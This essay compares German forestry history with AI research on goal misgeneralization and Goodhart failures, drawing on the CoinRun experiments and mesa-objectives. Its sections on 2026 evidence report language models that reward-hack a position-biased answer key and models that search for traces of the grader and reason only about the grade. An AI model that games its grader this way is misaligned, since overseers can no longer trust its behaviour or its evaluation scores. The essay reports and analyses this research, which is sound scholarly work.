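*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so a program that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward. They behave differently in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The paper calls the rewarded goal the *base objective* and the trained system's own goal the *mesa-objective*. In another of its examples,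 a cleaning robot ends up trying to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. This keeps the floors clean until the robot finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

They give several reasons why training might produce the wrong goal. Usually many goals fit the training data and only one of them is intended. A proxy can also be easier to act on. Evolution selects animals for passing on their genes, but a child who cared only about that would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing. It is much simpler for the child to dislike pain. (Hubinger and his co-authors offer evolution only as an analogy.)

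They also warn against inferring from a system's results that it has a goal. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without aiming at anything. In their sense, a system pursues a goal only if it searches among possible actions for those that score well by some internal standard, and a system that doesn't may have only a habit.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They credit Hubinger's paper as perhaps the first to draw the distinction explicitly, though people had discussed it informally since at least 2016. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The computer generates new levels, so the program being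 trained can't succeed by memorising a route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The team then put the coin in random places. The program still ran skilfully to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. To find out whether it was heading for the end wall or just going right, they made the wall passable. The program reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same program had learned different proxies.

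The program's goal generalised much better when the team placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach the program to find them anywhere.

In another of Langosco's games, the player earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the team reversed the proportions, the program took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

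A program with a proxy goal, such as the one that runs past the coin, scores badly on a reward that its makers wrote correctly, whereas a program that exploits a misspecified objective scores highly on that objective.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded ten small models for choosing the correct option, which was always A during training. They then tested the models with the correct answer in random positions. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the answers right, about the same as guessing. When trained with the answers shuffled, the same model got 67 percent right.

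Some models could still do the arithmetic. By one measure, the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct answer but then chose a wrong option, usually A, on about two-thirds of the questions. The figure was 19 percent under a simpler check that looked only for the right number in the reasoning. Retraining on shuffled answers fixed the problem in some models but not others. The largest Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems despite the same biased training, so flawed examples don't always produce a proxy.

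"Always choose A" is closer to a habit than a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to showing goals, though only in toy mazes. They trained 108 programs to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again on another target. Each training maze held a single object. When tested with two objects at once, the programs chose fairly consistently, though nothing in their training determined which object they should prefer. For about 90 percent of held-out pairs, a single ranking for each program correctly predicted which object it would reach more often. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted through the second, even for features that were no longer part of the target.

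It is hard to predict which feature a program will learn to pursue. Langosco and his colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow line, and it later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. By contrast, shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes.

The evidence on large commercial models is harder to interpret. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for when a model represents what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match, and considers this one kind of learned proxy. In one test transcript on the company's alignment blog, a model's reasoning includes the words ["we only care about grade for this conversation"]. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models from OpenAI's o3 line searched for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking,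 and did so more often late in training than early.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this kind of reasoning about the test makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. The reasoning was less frequent in the later GPT-5.5 than in the late o3 version, but the researchers who measured it say they can't show that it caused the models' actions. OpenAI's definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. In a LessWrong discussion, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant objects that unconditional reward-seeking poorly explains how the same models behave in everyday use.

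Even researchers who can read an AI model's reasoning and run the same test thousands of times have trouble telling a goal from a means to something else. Historians have much less evidence about what a nineteenth-century forester wanted.

### A wrong model or a failed measure

The forest could be compared to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level kept running there after the coin was moved. Sustained yield would be the coin, and a large first crop of spruce would be the right-hand end of the level. On this comparison, the foresters kept pursuing a large first crop after it had stopped leading to sustained yield.

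But this comparison assumes something about what the foresters wanted. Suppose a forester expects each of two successive crops to yield 640 cubic metres per hectare, but the second yields only 510. At least three faults could cause this shortfall.

| Fault | What he wants | What goes wrong | What he does when he finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | A lasting harvest | He assumes the site class is fixed, but it falls | Corrects the forecast and reconsiders planting spruce |
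| Failed proxy measure | A lasting harvest | He judges the forest by its present volume, which stays high while the soil gets worse | Looks for a better measure |
| Proxy goal | A high present volume for its own sake | He gets it, and later harvests shrink | Carries on |

The fixed site class was a wrong model, because foresters used it to forecast and weren't trying to raise it. Volume was a proxy measure, because they tried to raise it and took a high volume as a sign that the forest was in good condition.

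Showing that volume had become a proxy goal would require evidence of a forester who knew that high volume no longer meant a lasting harvest, was free to change course and still chose volume. For most of the nineteenth century nobody could have known this, because the second crops were still too young to show it. The people behind the later Saxon responses (Wiedemann's study and the circles of beech) seem to have still wanted a lasting harvest.

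Others kept planting spruce for reasons that don't require a proxy goal, such as its success in early trials and the need for wood after 1945. Soil rent could also justify accepting a smaller second crop. Soil rent was a different aim from sustained yield, but its supporters argued for it in print and officials wrote it into their procedures, so the stated objective had changed.

The growing stock is a slightly better candidate for a proxy goal than volume. Foresters need a full growing stock to supply a constant harvest, just as the player in Langosco's game needs keys to open chests. Many foresters fiercely resisted Pressler's advice to sell some of it. Baden's foresters kept accumulating timber while felling a smaller share of it each year, which looks a little like collecting more keys than they could use. But keeping a reserve is also sensible when nobody can forecast the harvest reliably,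 and Baden's inventories may be wrong.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure was it?

Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a measure can destroy its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could have occurred in the forests, but the causal kind best fits the claim that spruce spoiled its own soil.

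*Regressional* failure happens because a high score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose first crops average 500 cubic metres per hectare, one stand reaches 600, and half of the variation between stands comes from luck, such as good weather. That stand's next crop should then yield about 550, a drop of 8 percent with no damage to the soil. This may explain part of the supposed second-generation decline. Plochmann's account begins with stands that "grew excellently", and anyone who selects excellent first crops should expect the next ones to yield less. This effect can't explain a fall in the average yield of a whole forest.

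*Extremal* failure happens when pursuing a high score on a proxy leads to conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. A good spruce crop may have predicted the next one fairly well on the cold heights where spruce grew naturally, but it was a worse predictor on the lower, wetter land where foresters planted spruce to increase timber volume.

In a *causal* failure, the action itself changes the relationship. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills. If he builds enough in one place, they slow the wind and his measurements no longer apply. The plugged drainage channels on heavy clay are similar. To grow the first spruce crop, foresters replaced the broadleaved trees whose roots had made the channels, so the first crop's growth was a poor predictor of the second's.

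The windmill builder needn't have misunderstood anything at the start, but the foresters falsely believed that the site would stay the same. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which builds on the same classification, describes a *causal model failure* that fits the foresters' case more closely. In this kind of failure, someone acts on a mistaken account of what causes what, and the action breaks a connection that the account relied on.

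*Adversarial* failure requires another person with different aims. For example, a rule that let villagers take only dead wood gave them a reason to make more of it, so some gashed young trees and collected them once they had died. This harmed the timber, but it was unrelated to growing spruce after spruce on the same land.

Some of the errors were not Goodhart failures, because the foresters' pursuit of volume did not cause them. Drought and coal smoke would have made the forecasts too high whatever the foresters were trying to maximise. The faster growth of recent decades made the forecasts too low.

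Manheim and Garrabrant define all these failures in terms of a goal that the person in charge still intends. A Goodhart failure can therefore occur even if that person has good intentions throughout, so finding one doesn't show that anyone had acquired a proxy goal.

### Did foresters come to want neatness?

Scott claims that foresters came to want neatness itself. He writes that uniform stands began as an aid to management but quickly became "a powerful aesthetic". A senior forester might inspect a district as an officer reviews troops, and a guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble. Scott also quotes the historian Henry Lowood, who describes geometric perfection as "the outward sign of the well-managed forest".

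An outward sign is a proxy measure, which an inspector uses because he can't see in one afternoon how well a forest is growing. An aesthetic could instead be a proxy goal, because people who like straight rows may want them even when the rows bring no other benefit.

Neatness also had practical uses. According to Scott, less skilled crews could plant and fell a uniform stand by following a few rules, and logs of similar size were easier to sell. Clearing fallen spruce left bark beetles fewer places to breed. A forester who cared only about wood and money would therefore have kept a fairly tidy forest, just as a program whose only goal was the coin would have run to the right.

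If Scott is right that clearing undergrowth and dead wood impoverished the soil, though, keeping the forest tidy eventually reduced its yield. But he says foresters cleared it for easier access as well as for formal order, and a forester who clears brush so that horses can drag out logs isn't sacrificing wood for appearance.

One piece of evidence for a proxy goal would be a working plan or letter in which a forester admits that leaving the dead wood would improve later harvests, then orders it removed because it looks bad. Mishra's models did the same when they worked out the right answer and then chose A. The forester would also need to have no other reason to remove the wood, such as beetles, its price or the cost of working around it. Scott's account of forestry contains no such case.

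Other evidence from the period is mixed. The journal contributor who found rotting logs embarrassing clearly disliked the mess, but he may not have thought the logs did the forest any good. The reviewer who opposed leaving old trees to decay was worried about their price, and the case for weeding birch out of young spruce was also about wood.

Some foresters turned against tidiness when they saw a reason to. Gieseler did so over hollow trees, and others left twigs on the ground as manure. The man who tried to fool his supervisor to save nesting trees had evidently not come to prefer the tidier forest, though he had to act as if he did. These cases suggest that superiors enforced a standard their subordinates did not always share, but they are too few to show what most foresters wanted.

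Foresters who took the German methods abroad might provide a better test. Gifford Pinchot, who became chief forester of the United States, trained at a French school with a German-style curriculum, and the British hired a German to manage the forests of India and Burma. If men with this training insisted on neat, uniform stands where such stands grew badly, and kept doing so after seeing the results, that would be much stronger evidence of a proxy goal and fairly close to the case of the moved coin.

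### Can training shape a forest service?

One objection is that the comparison is mistaken because a forest service isn't a trained model. A forester comes to the job with his own aims, and he can read Hartig's rule and ask what it's for. LaCroix gives everyday examples of agents whose interests differ from those of the people they serve, such as an estate agent who wants a quick sale when the homeowner wants the best price. We can explain the estate agent's behaviour without a theory of training. Similarly, a guard who tidies his section before an inspection may simply want to keep his job.

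This is a good objection to calling the guard's behaviour a proxy goal, but it doesn't rule out proxy goals in institutions. Schools teach habits before students can judge them, inspectors praise some habits and punish others, and people who please the inspectors are probably more likely to be promoted and teach the next generation. Hubinger and his co-authors treat natural selection as a process that can produce goals, so their account isn't limited to computers. People can also come to value something they first did for a reward.

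However, the pressure is much weaker than in machine learning. Each round of training in Brown and Young's mazes lasted 3 million steps, whereas a forester inspected once a year would have 35 inspections in a 35-year career.

A forester's superiors also couldn't reward him for sustaining yields. A stand he planted in his first year was 35 years old when he retired and had another 45 years to grow, so nobody could promote him for the size of that harvest, let alone the one after it. They could reward only what they could see during his career, such as healthy seedlings, a balanced budget or straight rows.

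In CoinRun, by contrast, the program was rewarded for the right thing throughout training. If forestry inspectors rewarded neatness, a forester who kept his stands neat was doing what he was rewarded for. The service's written objective could be sound while the rewards it gave in practice were misspecified. The forester's behaviour would suggest a proxy goal only if it continued after the reward had gone, for example if he retired, bought a wood of his own and kept it neat even though this slowed its growth.

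That leaves the inspectors, who may have used neatness as a quick sign that a guard was doing his job, or may have come to prefer it to the wood it was supposed to indicate. We could confirm the second explanation by finding an inspector who marked down an untidy district even after reading accounts showing that it was growing more wood than its neighbours, with no greater risk or cost.
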